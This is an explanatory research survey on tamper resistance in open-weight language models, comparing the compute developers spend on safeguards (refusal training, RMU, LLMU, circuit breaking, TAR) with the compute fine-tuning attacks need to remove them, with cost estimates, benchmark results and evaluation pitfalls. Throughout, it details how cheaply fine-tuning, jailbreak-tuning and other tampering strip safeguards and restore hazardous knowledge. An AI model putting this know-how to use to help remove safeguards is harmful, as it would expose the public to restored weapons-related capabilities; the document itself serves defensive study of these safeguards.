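# Defender training compute and attacker recovery compute in tamper-resistance research

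## How to compare what a defense costs with what its removal costs

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Publishing them lets outside researchers study the model and lets users run it on their own machines and adapt it to their own work. It also removes most of the controls that a company keeps when it serves a model over the internet. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that users can switch off any filter that ships with the weights, and that nobody can monitor use centrally or recall the copies. When a version of GPT-4o turned out in April 2025 to flatter users excessively, OpenAI went back to the previous one. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people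 were downloading more than three million times a month.

Protection for such a model has to be built into its weights. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Unlearning further trains a model that has already learned something dangerous, so that it loses or suppresses that knowledge. Data filtering removes text on the dangerous topic before training begins.

A tampering attack is a change to a model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while running) meant to remove a safeguard. Researchers mostly test fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on examples the attacker chooses. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also lists pruning, merging, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) and several other interventions, and concludes that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against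 all these kinds of attack. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A developer can therefore hope only to make removal take more resources, and building such a defense also takes resources, mostly computation.

### An attacker with a small budget

A threat model describes an attacker's knowledge and resources. The usual one in this field limits the attacker's compute budget and little else. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker with full access to the weights and a bounded amount of compute, such as 500 fine-tuning steps. (A step is one update of the weights, computed from one batch of examples.) The paper excludes attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the compute used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from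 raw text, because they could train a model without safeguards instead.

An attacker can also get around a defense by distillation, which means training a fresh model to imitate the protected model's outputs. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) say this takes compute on the same order as pretraining, and they assume the attacker has far less than either requires. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), which protects image generators, excludes distillation from its scope because no defense in the weights can withstand it.

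However strong a safeguard is, an attacker therefore needs no more resources than it takes to obtain a substitute. That can be far less than training a model requires, since someone else's model may serve just as well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, rates Beam's marginal contribution to biological-weapons capability as immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline. Where that is so, even a strong safeguard on one model leaves the attacker with a free alternative.

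Sakamoto and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle. The remaining choice is which attacker to consider. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the average user, who may remove a safeguard by accident, from the worst-case adversary, who tries to remove it. Most work on tamper resistance, including this paper, concentrates on the adversary, because one successful attack can be enough to cause the harm.

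### The measures, and how they disagree

Defender compute, D, is the extra computation a developer spends on a safeguard, beyond what the unprotected model would have cost. Recovery compute, A, is the least computation with which a known attack brings the blocked behavior or knowledge back to a stated level. Three ratios build on these:

- defender-to-attacker ratio = D / A
- attacker cost multiplier = A on the protected model / compute for the same result on the unprotected model
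- recovery fraction = A / compute used to train the model from scratch

A developer wants a low defender-to-attacker ratio, a high multiplier and a high recovery fraction, but a safeguard can easily achieve one without the others. In an invented example, a model took a million GPU-hours to train, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. Without a safeguard, one GPU-hour of fine-tuning brings out the dangerous behavior. The developer can choose between two safeguards, Heavy and Light.

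| | Heavy | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Defender compute, D | 10,000 GPU-hours | 50 GPU-hours |
| Recovery compute, A | 100 GPU-hours | 5 GPU-hours |
| Defender-to-attacker ratio | 100 | 10 |
| Attacker cost multiplier | 100 | 5 |
| Recovery fraction | 0.01% | 0.0005% |

Light does ten times better than Heavy on the defender-to-attacker ratio, but Heavy does twenty times better on the multiplier. A paper introducing Heavy could truthfully report that it makes an attack require a hundred times as much compute. Both defenses have a very poor recovery fraction. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the developer spends $30,000 on Heavy and an attacker spends $300 to remove it, too little to deter anyone with a serious purpose.

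These ratios don't account for how many people must spend the compute. The developer spends D once, however many copies are released, so Sakamoto and colleagues put no limit on the defender's compute in their formal definition of a locking factor. They also note that one attacker can recover an unlocked model and distribute it to the rest, in which case A is spent once for the whole world.

### From fine-tuning steps to dollars

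D and A seldom come in the same unit. Researchers generally count resistance in fine-tuning steps survived, as a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, observes, while they report the cost of a defense in GPU-hours, as a share of training, or not at all. A step has no fixed size, so the conversion has to begin with what is in it:

- tokens = steps × batch size × sequence length
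- FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
- GPU-hours = FLOPs / (FLOPs per second that one GPU achieves × 3,600)
- dollars = GPU-hours × rental price

A token is a word or part of a word, and the batch size is the number of text sequences processed in each training step. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The factor of six covers roughly two operations per parameter to run a token through the model and four to calculate how each parameter should change.

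*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), a benchmark for tamper resistance, uses a fine-tuning run of 500 steps, with 8 sequences per step and 2,048 tokens per sequence, for a total of 8.2 million tokens. On a model with 8 billion parameters, this takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

Converting FLOPs to GPU-hours requires a realistic processor speed, which can be estimated from a larger experiment. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They report that this took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. If that is the time for one run, the run took 34 GPU-hours, and each processor ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second. At that speed, the 500-step run needs a little over one GPU-hour. At $3 per GPU-hour, it costs about $3, and the larger run costs about $100.

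Those calculations show why a step count alone is misleading. Qi and colleagues list attacks with 64 sequences per step. At the same sequence length, 500 of those steps would process eight times as many tokens as 500 of Dahlgren and Muhamed's. Multiplying steps, batch size and sequence length also gives only the maximum number of tokens, because some sequences are shorter than the limit. O'Brien and colleagues describe up to 10,000 steps with 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which would total 328 million tokens if every sequence were full.

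The factor of six FLOPs per parameter per token also needs care. O'Brien and colleagues measured about 8.32 in their own pretraining, mainly because they saved memory by redoing some calculations, which gave 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs for a full training run. Their 305-million-token attack is 0.055 percent of training compute if the factor of six is used for both the attack and training, and 0.040 percent if it is used only for the attack. Using the same factor for both avoids this discrepancy, which is small by the standards of this field.

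FLOPs and GPU-hours can differ much more widely. Passing the training data through O'Brien and colleagues' most compute-intensive filter took an estimated 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which would take about 210 GPU-hours at the speed above. The filtering run actually used 80 Nvidia H100 GPUs for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 GPU-hours. Part of that time presumably went to the keyword search, which runs on CPUs and isn't included in the FLOP count. GPU-hours are the better unit for estimating what a developer or an attacker actually pays, while FLOPs are easier to compare across papers that used different hardware.

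### Accounting choices that change the answer

What D should include is open to dispute. O'Brien and colleagues' most compute-intensive filter added 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, including the compute used to build it, or 0.83 percent of the training run. Giving an existing model the same protection requires training it again from the beginning, so the safeguard then takes the full 3.2 × 10²² FLOPs, about 120 times as much. D is defined as the added compute, which is the right figure for a developer who plans ahead.

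D excludes most of the compute used for research. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* reports about 35 hours of protective training and another 36 of tamper-resistance training on a single consumer graphics card. Those 71 hours exclude testing, which meant running a fifty-epoch attack (fifty passes over the attack data) at every recorded stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues paid for all their pretraining runs under a $476,000 compute contract, but that sum is a poor guide to what the next developer would pay to copy the finished recipe.

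The attacker's cost can likewise be counted as one successful run or as the whole search that led to it. Sakamoto and colleagues count the search, since an attacker has to find settings that work before using them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran 40 trials for each pairing of an attack with a model and kept the most harmful result that left the model usable. Forty runs at the $3 above would cost about $120. That seems the fair figure for the first attacker to face a new defense, but once somebody publishes settings that work, later attackers pay for only one run.

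Compute leaves out data and labor. The attack in a paper usually runs on a dataset that researchers have already assembled, so the simulated attacker gets it free. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they say it is unclear whether obtaining the training data could be a meaningful bottleneck. If it could, A in dollars of compute understates the real obstacle, perhaps badly. Labor, by contrast, is becoming less of an obstacle. The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that once an attacker has a model able to help with the engineering, tamper resistance largely becomes a matter of raising costs.

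A defense may also make the model less capable, which compute figures don't measure. When Hossain and colleagues applied two published defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, to Llama models, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 38–46 percent to 7–9 percent, about the level of guessing. Fine-tuning the defended models still produced harmful answers. One way to express this damage as compute is to estimate how much less training would have produced an equally weak model. If Heavy, in the invented example, left its model performing like one with half the training, then 500,000 wasted GPU-hours would be added to the 10,000 in D, and the defender-to-attacker ratio would rise from 100 to 5,100.

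Dahlgren and Muhamed instead include model quality in the score. At regular intervals during the attack, they multiply the model's error rate on dangerous questions by its accuracy on ordinary ones, then add up the products over the whole run. A wrecked model scores badly even if it knows nothing about weapons, and a safeguard that holds for 400 steps before collapsing scores higher than one that collapses at step 50. The total is good for ranking models, but it can't be read as an amount of compute.

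### The score that counts as recovery

A can be measured only after someone specifies how much capability the attacker must recover. For dangerous knowledge, the usual measure is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice benchmark covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, and it cost more than $200,000 to develop. An early version had 4,157 questions, and later papers use 3,668. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent.

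The WMDP questions avoid the most hazardous information and instead test knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a similar caution about the chemistry questions. An attack that restores a WMDP score has therefore restored less than a dangerous capability, which could take more compute to recover.

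The benchmark has weaknesses as a measure of recovery at both the low and high ends of its score range. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions, so a rise from 25 to 46 percent might reflect a test-taking trick rather than any knowledge of biology. They made two stricter versions. The first keeps only the 868 questions that three other language models failed to answer from the options alone. The second has the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives.

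The score that counts as full recovery depends on the model. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 78 to 86 percent for four open models, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until the unfiltered version reached about 50 percent. A fixed threshold of 60 percent would be a partial recovery for the first group and unattainable for the second. The sensible target is therefore the score of the same model without its safeguard.

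The wording of the test matters as well. Qi and colleagues examined an early release of a model with TAR, the safeguard of Tamirisa and colleagues, which scored near 25 percent on the biology questions in the standard format. When they put the same questions in the model's chat format and read the answers in full, it scored above 45 percent. Much of the knowledge was available without any tampering, at a recovery compute of zero. (A later release did not have this flaw.)

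Sample size affects where a recovery curve crosses a threshold. Dahlgren and Muhamed score each model on 100 questions per benchmark, so each score has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points either way. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* uses all 1,273 biology questions, which reduces the margin to about two points.

When the safeguard is refusal, knowledge tests are irrelevant, so researchers grade the model's answers to harmful requests. An attack can appear to succeed on this measure by ruining the model. Hossain and colleagues found that unrestricted fine-tuning for harmfulness lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 percent to 18 percent. They therefore count an attack as successful only if the model keeps at least nine-tenths of its original score.

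### Why surviving a test gives only a lower bound

Recovery compute is the least compute with which any attack succeeds, so an attack that succeeds after 100 GPU-hours proves that recovery compute is at most 100 GPU-hours. If an attack has still failed when the testers stop at 100 GPU-hours, they have shown only that this attack, with these settings, needs more. A different attack, or the same one with other settings, might succeed in two GPU-hours.

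*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines recovery time as the first step at which the attacker's expected error falls to a set threshold, minimized over a stated family of attacks. A guarantee of slow recovery therefore holds only for that family, and any preparation before the first step has to be counted separately. Preparation can matter a good deal because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, and fine-tuning is faster from some than from others. The result of a test that starts from the published weights may therefore depend on which of these equivalent sets the developer happened to publish.

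Chance alone can turn a failed attack into a successful one. Qi and colleagues repeated the published test of a defense called Representation Noising with the same protected model, code and settings, but they shuffled the fine-tuning data, which the original test had fed in a fixed order. They ran the attack five times, and at two of the learning rates (the setting for how far each step moves the weights) the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. The original result was genuine, since it fell within the range they observed, but an attacker can run the attack several times and keep the best result. Five runs take five times as much compute as one, which is still very little here.

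This helps to explain a gap that Casper and colleagues describe. Papers introducing a defense often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but when other teams attack the defenses, the best resistance Casper and colleagues know of is around several hundred steps. (Examples and steps are different units, so the gap is smaller than it looks from the raw numbers.) Qi and colleagues suggest stating such claims as narrowly as a safe's security rating. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

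Longer tests help, within the same limits. The filtered models were still resistant when O'Brien and colleagues ended their attack, so recovery through that kind of fine-tuning takes more than about 34 GPU-hours, but the experiment doesn't show how much more. A lower bound on A gives an upper bound on the defender-to-attacker ratio. For example, if testers gave up on Heavy after 100 GPU-hours, its ratio against the attacks they tried would be at most 100, and possibly far lower. The ratio could also turn out far higher, because later attacks can only reduce A, and by then the developer has already spent D and released the weights.

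## Ordinary refusal training and unlearning: cheap to add and cheap to remove

Tamirisa and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models often reuse safeguards that companies designed for models served over the internet. Those safeguards only had to withstand users who type prompts. Adding them and removing them both take little compute, and these two amounts are the baseline for every defense aimed specifically at tampering.

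### How the methods work

Refusal training usually relies on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people write and compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization gets a similar result from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without the second model. Neither method removes a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects when it trains the model to refuse.

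Unlearning goes after the knowledge. Ordinary training changes the weights so as to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, reverse this for text that the model should forget. Their method, which later papers call LLMU, starts from gradient ascent:

- new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the loss on the unwanted text

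With gradient ascent alone, the model produced nonsense in reply to both harmful and harmless prompts after about 1,000 batches. Yao and colleagues therefore add a term that pairs harmful prompts with random, mismatched answers, and they use ordinary text to preserve the rest of the model's behavior.

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), from Li and colleagues, changes the model's activations instead of its predictions. Its loss has two parts:

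- loss = ‖h(forget) − target‖² + α × ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h is the activations at one layer of the model being trained, h₀ is those of the original model, and α is the weight on preserving ordinary abilities. In the first version, CUT, the target was the original activation shifted from "expert" toward "novice". Li and colleagues found the direction of this shift by comparing the model's activations on a prompt calling it a novice in, say, bioterrorism with those on a prompt calling it an expert. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) states that the current version of RMU perturbs the activations regardless of which features they encode.

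*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breaking, which also works on activations. The method trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. The adapters are trained to leave activations unchanged on harmless examples and to turn them at right angles to their original direction on harmful ones, which scrambles the information the model would have used to continue. Developers can apply the method to refusals or to a body of knowledge.

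### What they cost to add

All these unlearning methods need only a short additional training run. RMU uses especially few resources because it computes the loss at one layer and updates the weights of only three, which saves enough memory for Li and colleagues to apply it to a model with 34 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues report that LLMU takes about as much compute as light fine-tuning. In one comparison, it stopped harmful output better than RLHF did, using 2 percent of the computing time.

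Results on LLMU also give a rough ratio of defender to attacker compute. Yao and colleagues applied plain gradient ascent to OPT-1.3B (1.3 billion parameters). After about 200 batches, the loss was high enough to look like success, but the model still answered harmful prompts. It stopped answering them after about 1,000 batches. To test an attack, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned an LLMU-protected model on biology text. In under 20 steps, the loss returned to the range where WMDP scores recover.

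- D/A ≈ 1,000 defensive steps / 20 attack steps = 50

The true ratio could easily be 5 or several hundred. The two experiments used different models and removed different things (harmful answers in one, biological knowledge in the other). The full LLMU method also does more work per step than plain gradient ascent, which raises D. Batch size matters at least as much. Tamirisa and colleagues' attacks used batches of up to 128 sequences, and if the attacker's batches were ten times the size of the developer's, the ratio would drop to 5.

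The developer uses 50 times as much compute as the attacker, but both amounts are small. Suppose both sides train an 8-billion-parameter model with 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. At 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second and $3 per GPU-hour, the developer's 1,000 steps take about 4.4 GPU-hours and cost $13, while the attacker's 20 steps take five minutes and cost 26 cents. Saving $13 would not give a developer reason to skip the safeguard, so the problem is how little an attacker has to spend to remove it.

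Refusal training looks much worse by the same calculation. If RLHF takes fifty times as long as LLMU, and an attacker can undo it just as quickly, the ratio runs into the thousands. But counting all of RLHF would overstate D, because RLHF also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and a developer would do most of it even without a safety purpose. The part that teaches refusals is probably a small fraction, and nobody accounts for it separately.

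Using more compute for these methods does not reliably increase resistance. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking alone and combined with latent adversarial training, in which an adversary disturbs the model's activations during training to provoke the unwanted behavior. They ran four adversarial steps for every training step, and each adversarial step needs its own forward and backward pass, so the combination should use roughly five times as much compute per update. The two versions performed about equally overall, although the combined one held up better against some prompt-based attacks.

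Lost ability may be a bigger drawback of unlearning than the compute it takes. With CUT, Li and colleagues lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. Yi-34B's MMLU score fell more, from 72.9 to 69.0. The loss was concentrated in virology and computer security, where CUT removed much of the introductory knowledge along with the hazardous material. This would make the model less useful to a university that wanted it for teaching virology.

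### What it takes to undo them

Li and colleagues had some reason to think that CUT changed more than the models' outputs. Simple classifiers trained on the treated models' activations recovered the right answers only slightly more often than chance. They also ran GCG, an automated search for prompts that break a safeguard, against Yi-34B. The search succeeded against the untreated model in fewer than 50 steps. Against the treated model, it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on an Nvidia A100. The test covered just two questions, one from biology and one from cybersecurity, but taken at face value it implies that CUT multiplied the compute an attacker needs by more than 50.

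Fine-tuning gets around this. Tamirisa and colleagues applied RMU and LLMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks on each protected model, most of them 500 steps long. The post-attack scores are averages over all the attacks, including those that failed.

| WMDP subject | Safeguard | Before attack | After attack | No safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 70.5% |
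| Biology | LLMU | 29.9% | 61.3% | 70.5% |
| Chemistry | RMU | 27.5% | 46.0% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry | LLMU | 30.1% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 29.5% | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity | LLMU | 27.6% | 41.3% | 46.4% |

In biology, the average attack restored 86 percent of what RMU had removed and 77 percent of what LLMU had removed. These averages understate how much an attacker would recover, because an attacker keeps the best run.

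Refusals held up no better. Tamirisa and colleagues ran five fine-tuning attacks on several models, then used a fixed set of test prompts to try to get harmful answers from them. The attempts succeeded 72.5 percent of the time on ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 84.8 percent on the same model with circuit breaking, so by this measure circuit breaking did not make the attacks any harder.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, got a somewhat more favorable result. O'Brien and colleagues cite their benchmark as showing that circuit breaking was the most tamper-resistant method then available. The two findings are compatible, since Che and colleagues tried to recover suppressed biological knowledge rather than break refusals. But Che and colleagues also conclude that even defenses designed to resist tampering "can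 be easily undone", and their longest fine-tuning attack ran for 16 steps.

A likely reason is that fine-tuning a finished model leaves its underlying capabilities largely intact. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who argue that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" over these capabilities, and that a little further training on a relevant task revives them. Removing a wrapper is far less work for an attacker than teaching the model biology.

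### How large the published attacks were

O'Brien and colleagues collected the sizes of earlier fine-tuning attacks that tried to draw dual-use biological information from models with at least a billion parameters. The sizes vary widely. A 2024 paper by Hu and colleagues used at most 8 steps, while another 2024 paper, by Łucki and colleagues, used up to 3,000 steps but with only one example per step. The selection below adds an estimate of the compute each attack would need on an 8-billion-parameter model, assuming that every sequence is 2,048 tokens long. One such sequence takes about one second on one GPU.

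| Attacks by | Most distinct examples | Largest batch | Most steps | GPU time, at most | Cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 31 seconds | $0.03 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 17 minutes | $0.84 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 49 minutes | $2.50 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 17 hours | $52 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 17 hours | $52 |
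| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 44 hours | $131 |

These are the largest runs that each team tried, so they don't show how small a successful run could be. O'Brien and colleagues warn that some, including those of Qi and colleagues, went on much longer than a successful attack required. They also took the maximum in each column separately, so the largest batch and the longest run may come from different experiments, and multiplying them can give the size of a run that nobody carried out. Treating the last column as recovery compute would make these safeguards look far stronger than they are.

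Łucki and colleagues' 3,000 small steps would cost only about three times as much as Che and colleagues' 16.

### TamperBench: 21 models and nine attacks

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, is the broadest test so far and covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened, one of them with circuit breaking. The nine kinds of tampering included fine-tuning on harmful examples, fine-tuning on harmless text (to imitate a user who weakens a safeguard by accident) and an attack on the model's internal representations that leaves the weights unchanged. The benchmark uses StrongREJECT, which grades answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are.

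At least one attack succeeded against every model while preserving 90% of its general ability, and every model's worst-case score was above 0.74. Among undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Jailbreak-tuning, a variant of harmful fine-tuning, was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82, so an attacker who didn't know about jailbreak-tuning would do almost as well.

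Most of the hardened models resisted malicious tampering little better than the plain model. After tampering, plain Llama-3-8B-Instruct still refused about 10 percent of harmful requests, and the versions with circuit breaking and three other defenses refused between 9 and 13 percent. Only TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, did much better, at 38 percent, but it also greatly reduced the model's general ability.

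Some apparent resistance to tampering came from a model's limited capability. After tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.84, though they refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

Hossain and colleagues then built 21 more defended models by applying seven published defenses to three base models. Four of the defenses (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Booster trains a model so that one step of harmful fine-tuning gains as little as possible. It did look successful when Hossain and colleagues checked their implementation on Llama-2-7B with a LoRA attack, where it cut the harmfulness score from 0.18 to 0.03.

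They also tested some of the defenses against a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful data. After they tuned Booster's settings against that attack, the score on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but it was still at least 0.82 against the full-strength attack. The 2 percent limit makes sense for a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, where an attacker must hide harmful examples among innocent ones. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to stay within that limit, so the result is no evidence that Booster increases the compute that person needs.

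Booster gives a second estimate of D/A, this time with defender and attacker compute on the same models. The largest defensive run in the search made two passes over 10,000 safe and 10,000 harmful examples of up to 512 tokens each. In each pass, Booster processes the harmful examples again after simulating an attack, for a total of about 31 million tokens. The longest attack ran for 1,024 steps of 16 sequences and used at most 34 million tokens.

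- D/A against the longest attack ≈ 31 million / 34 million ≈ 0.9
- D/A against the shortest attack (16 steps) ≈ 31 million / 0.5 million ≈ 60

The ratio depends on how many steps the successful attacks needed, but TamperBench reports how harmful a model became within a given budget, not the smallest budget an attack needed. Even at a ratio of 0.9, which looks respectable, the defense had failed, and both sides had used about the same small amount of compute.

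### What the search adds to the bill

Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and fine-tuning attack, and each trial used one of six run lengths: 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 steps. If every length came up equally often, the average trial would be 333 steps. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a trial of that length takes at most 1.5 GPU-hours, or $4.40, so the 40-trial search costs at most about $175. Grading the 40 resulting models adds to the cost, but most training examples are presumably well short of the 2,048-token limit, which lowers the training cost considerably.

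So the search multiplies the attacker's compute by forty and still leaves it below the price of a cheap laptop. Trying all eight fine-tuning attacks would bring the total to $1,400, although the small differences between the best methods make that a poor use of money. (Hossain and colleagues did not search over settings for the representation attack, because each run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run. It also did less damage to models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it was poor value on both counts.)

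A developer who wants a well-tuned defense also has to search for good settings. Hossain and colleagues ran 30 trials to tune Booster, and each trial required training a defended model and then attacking it. Counting the search on both sides therefore changes the ratio much less than counting it on just one side. A paper that counted 40 trials for the attacker but only the final run for the developer would make its defense look considerably stronger than it is.

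### Larger models

The few large models that Hossain and colleagues tested were no more resistant than their smaller versions. With 64 harmful examples and a 30-trial search, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under LoRA fine-tuning. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

The cost per token rises with the number of parameters. One pass over 64 full-length examples on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about nine GPU-minutes, or 46 cents. If the 30 trials covered the same run lengths as the main experiment, the average trial would cost at most $38 and the whole search about $1,150. These figures are for a Llama-era model released in 2024, but the same arithmetic applies to newer models. For the same kind of safeguard, the attacker's and developer's costs both grow in proportion to model size, so D/A stays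 roughly the same.

Attackers also needed little data. With 64 harmful examples, which can be assembled in an afternoon, the best scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were about 0.63. Using 3,000 examples raised them only to about 0.7.

Removing refusals takes little compute compared with other things a serious attacker might do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at the company used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, training it with web browsing for biology and on hacking challenges for cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the resulting model still fell short of OpenAI's closed o3 model and was at most marginally better at biology than other open models. These results helped persuade OpenAI to publish the weights. Few outsiders could match this attempt,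 so it would be useful to know how much compute it took, but O'Brien and colleagues note that the paper gives no figures for examples, batch size or steps.

Most people who want a model without refusals don't pay even the small sums above. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Anyone who downloads one of these versions needs no recovery compute.

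## Adversarial training against simulated attacks: TAR

Ordinary safeguards are easy to remove partly because developers train only for how the finished model behaves, without checking how it would behave after someone else trained it further. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, builds that check into training. The developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model, then adjusts the original to make the same attack less effective. This simulation takes compute, and the TAR paper argues that using more compute makes a safeguard last longer.

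### How the training works

The version of TAR for dangerous knowledge starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and first adds an unlearning safeguard called Random Mapping, which assigns each token a fixed random vector. On hazardous text, training pushes the model's activations at each token toward that token's vector, while a second loss term preserves the model's predictions on ordinary text. Random Mapping alone lowers accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 70.5 to 27.3 percent, close to guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raise it back to 61.6 percent on average.

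The second stage has an inner loop that simulates an attack and an outer loop that updates the model. Each round of the outer loop goes as follows:

1. Starting from the current weights, the developer runs a 64-step fine-tuning attack.
2. At intervals along the attack, the developer measures a "tamper-resistance loss" on separate hazardous text. The loss is low if the attack is failing.
3. The developer returns to the weights from before the attack and updates them to lower that loss, while also preserving ordinary abilities.

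The quantity to minimize is a weighted sum:

- total loss = λ₁ × average tamper-resistance loss after the simulated attacks + λ₂ × loss on ordinary text

TAR's tamper-resistance loss maximizes entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions over its vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so entropy can reach ln(128,256) ≈ 11.76, when every token is equally likely. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried using the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed. The model learned to raise the attacker's loss sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the loss stayed low in later steps. With the entropy loss, the attack eventually failed at all 64 steps.

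The developer also needs to know how a change in the original weights, θ, would affect the loss at the attacked weights, θ′. An exact answer means tracing the change through every step of the attack, which is impractical with billions of weights. TAR uses a first-order approximation, treating the attack as a fixed shift (θ′ = θ + shift) and applying the gradient found at θ′ directly to θ:

- exact gradient = (∂θ′/∂θ)ᵀ × ∇L(θ′)
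- TAR's gradient = ∇L(θ′)

This ignores the fact that an attacker starting from slightly different weights would take a slightly different path.

Another shortcut is to reuse the intermediate points of a single attack. A 64-step attack passes through the end points of shorter attacks of every length from 1 to 63 steps. Running all 64 attacks separately would take 2,080 steps, about 32 times as many. However, the attacks taken from one path resemble one another more than separate runs would. Tamirisa and colleagues save further compute by measuring the tamper-resistance loss at only some of the points, for example every fourth one.

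### The ratio for biosecurity

The biosecurity safeguard took 750 rounds, with 64 sequences in each batch:

- simulated attack steps = 750 × 64 = 48,000
- additional gradient computations, at every fourth step = 750 × 16 = 12,000
- D ≈ 60,000 steps

Tamirisa and colleagues then tested the model with 26 fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each, 22 of them with the same batch size.

- D / compute of one test attack = 48,000 / 500 to 60,000 / 500 ≈ 100 to 120

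The range depends on whether D includes the extra gradient computations. Both figures exclude Random Mapping, the updates on ordinary text, and the developers' search for good settings.

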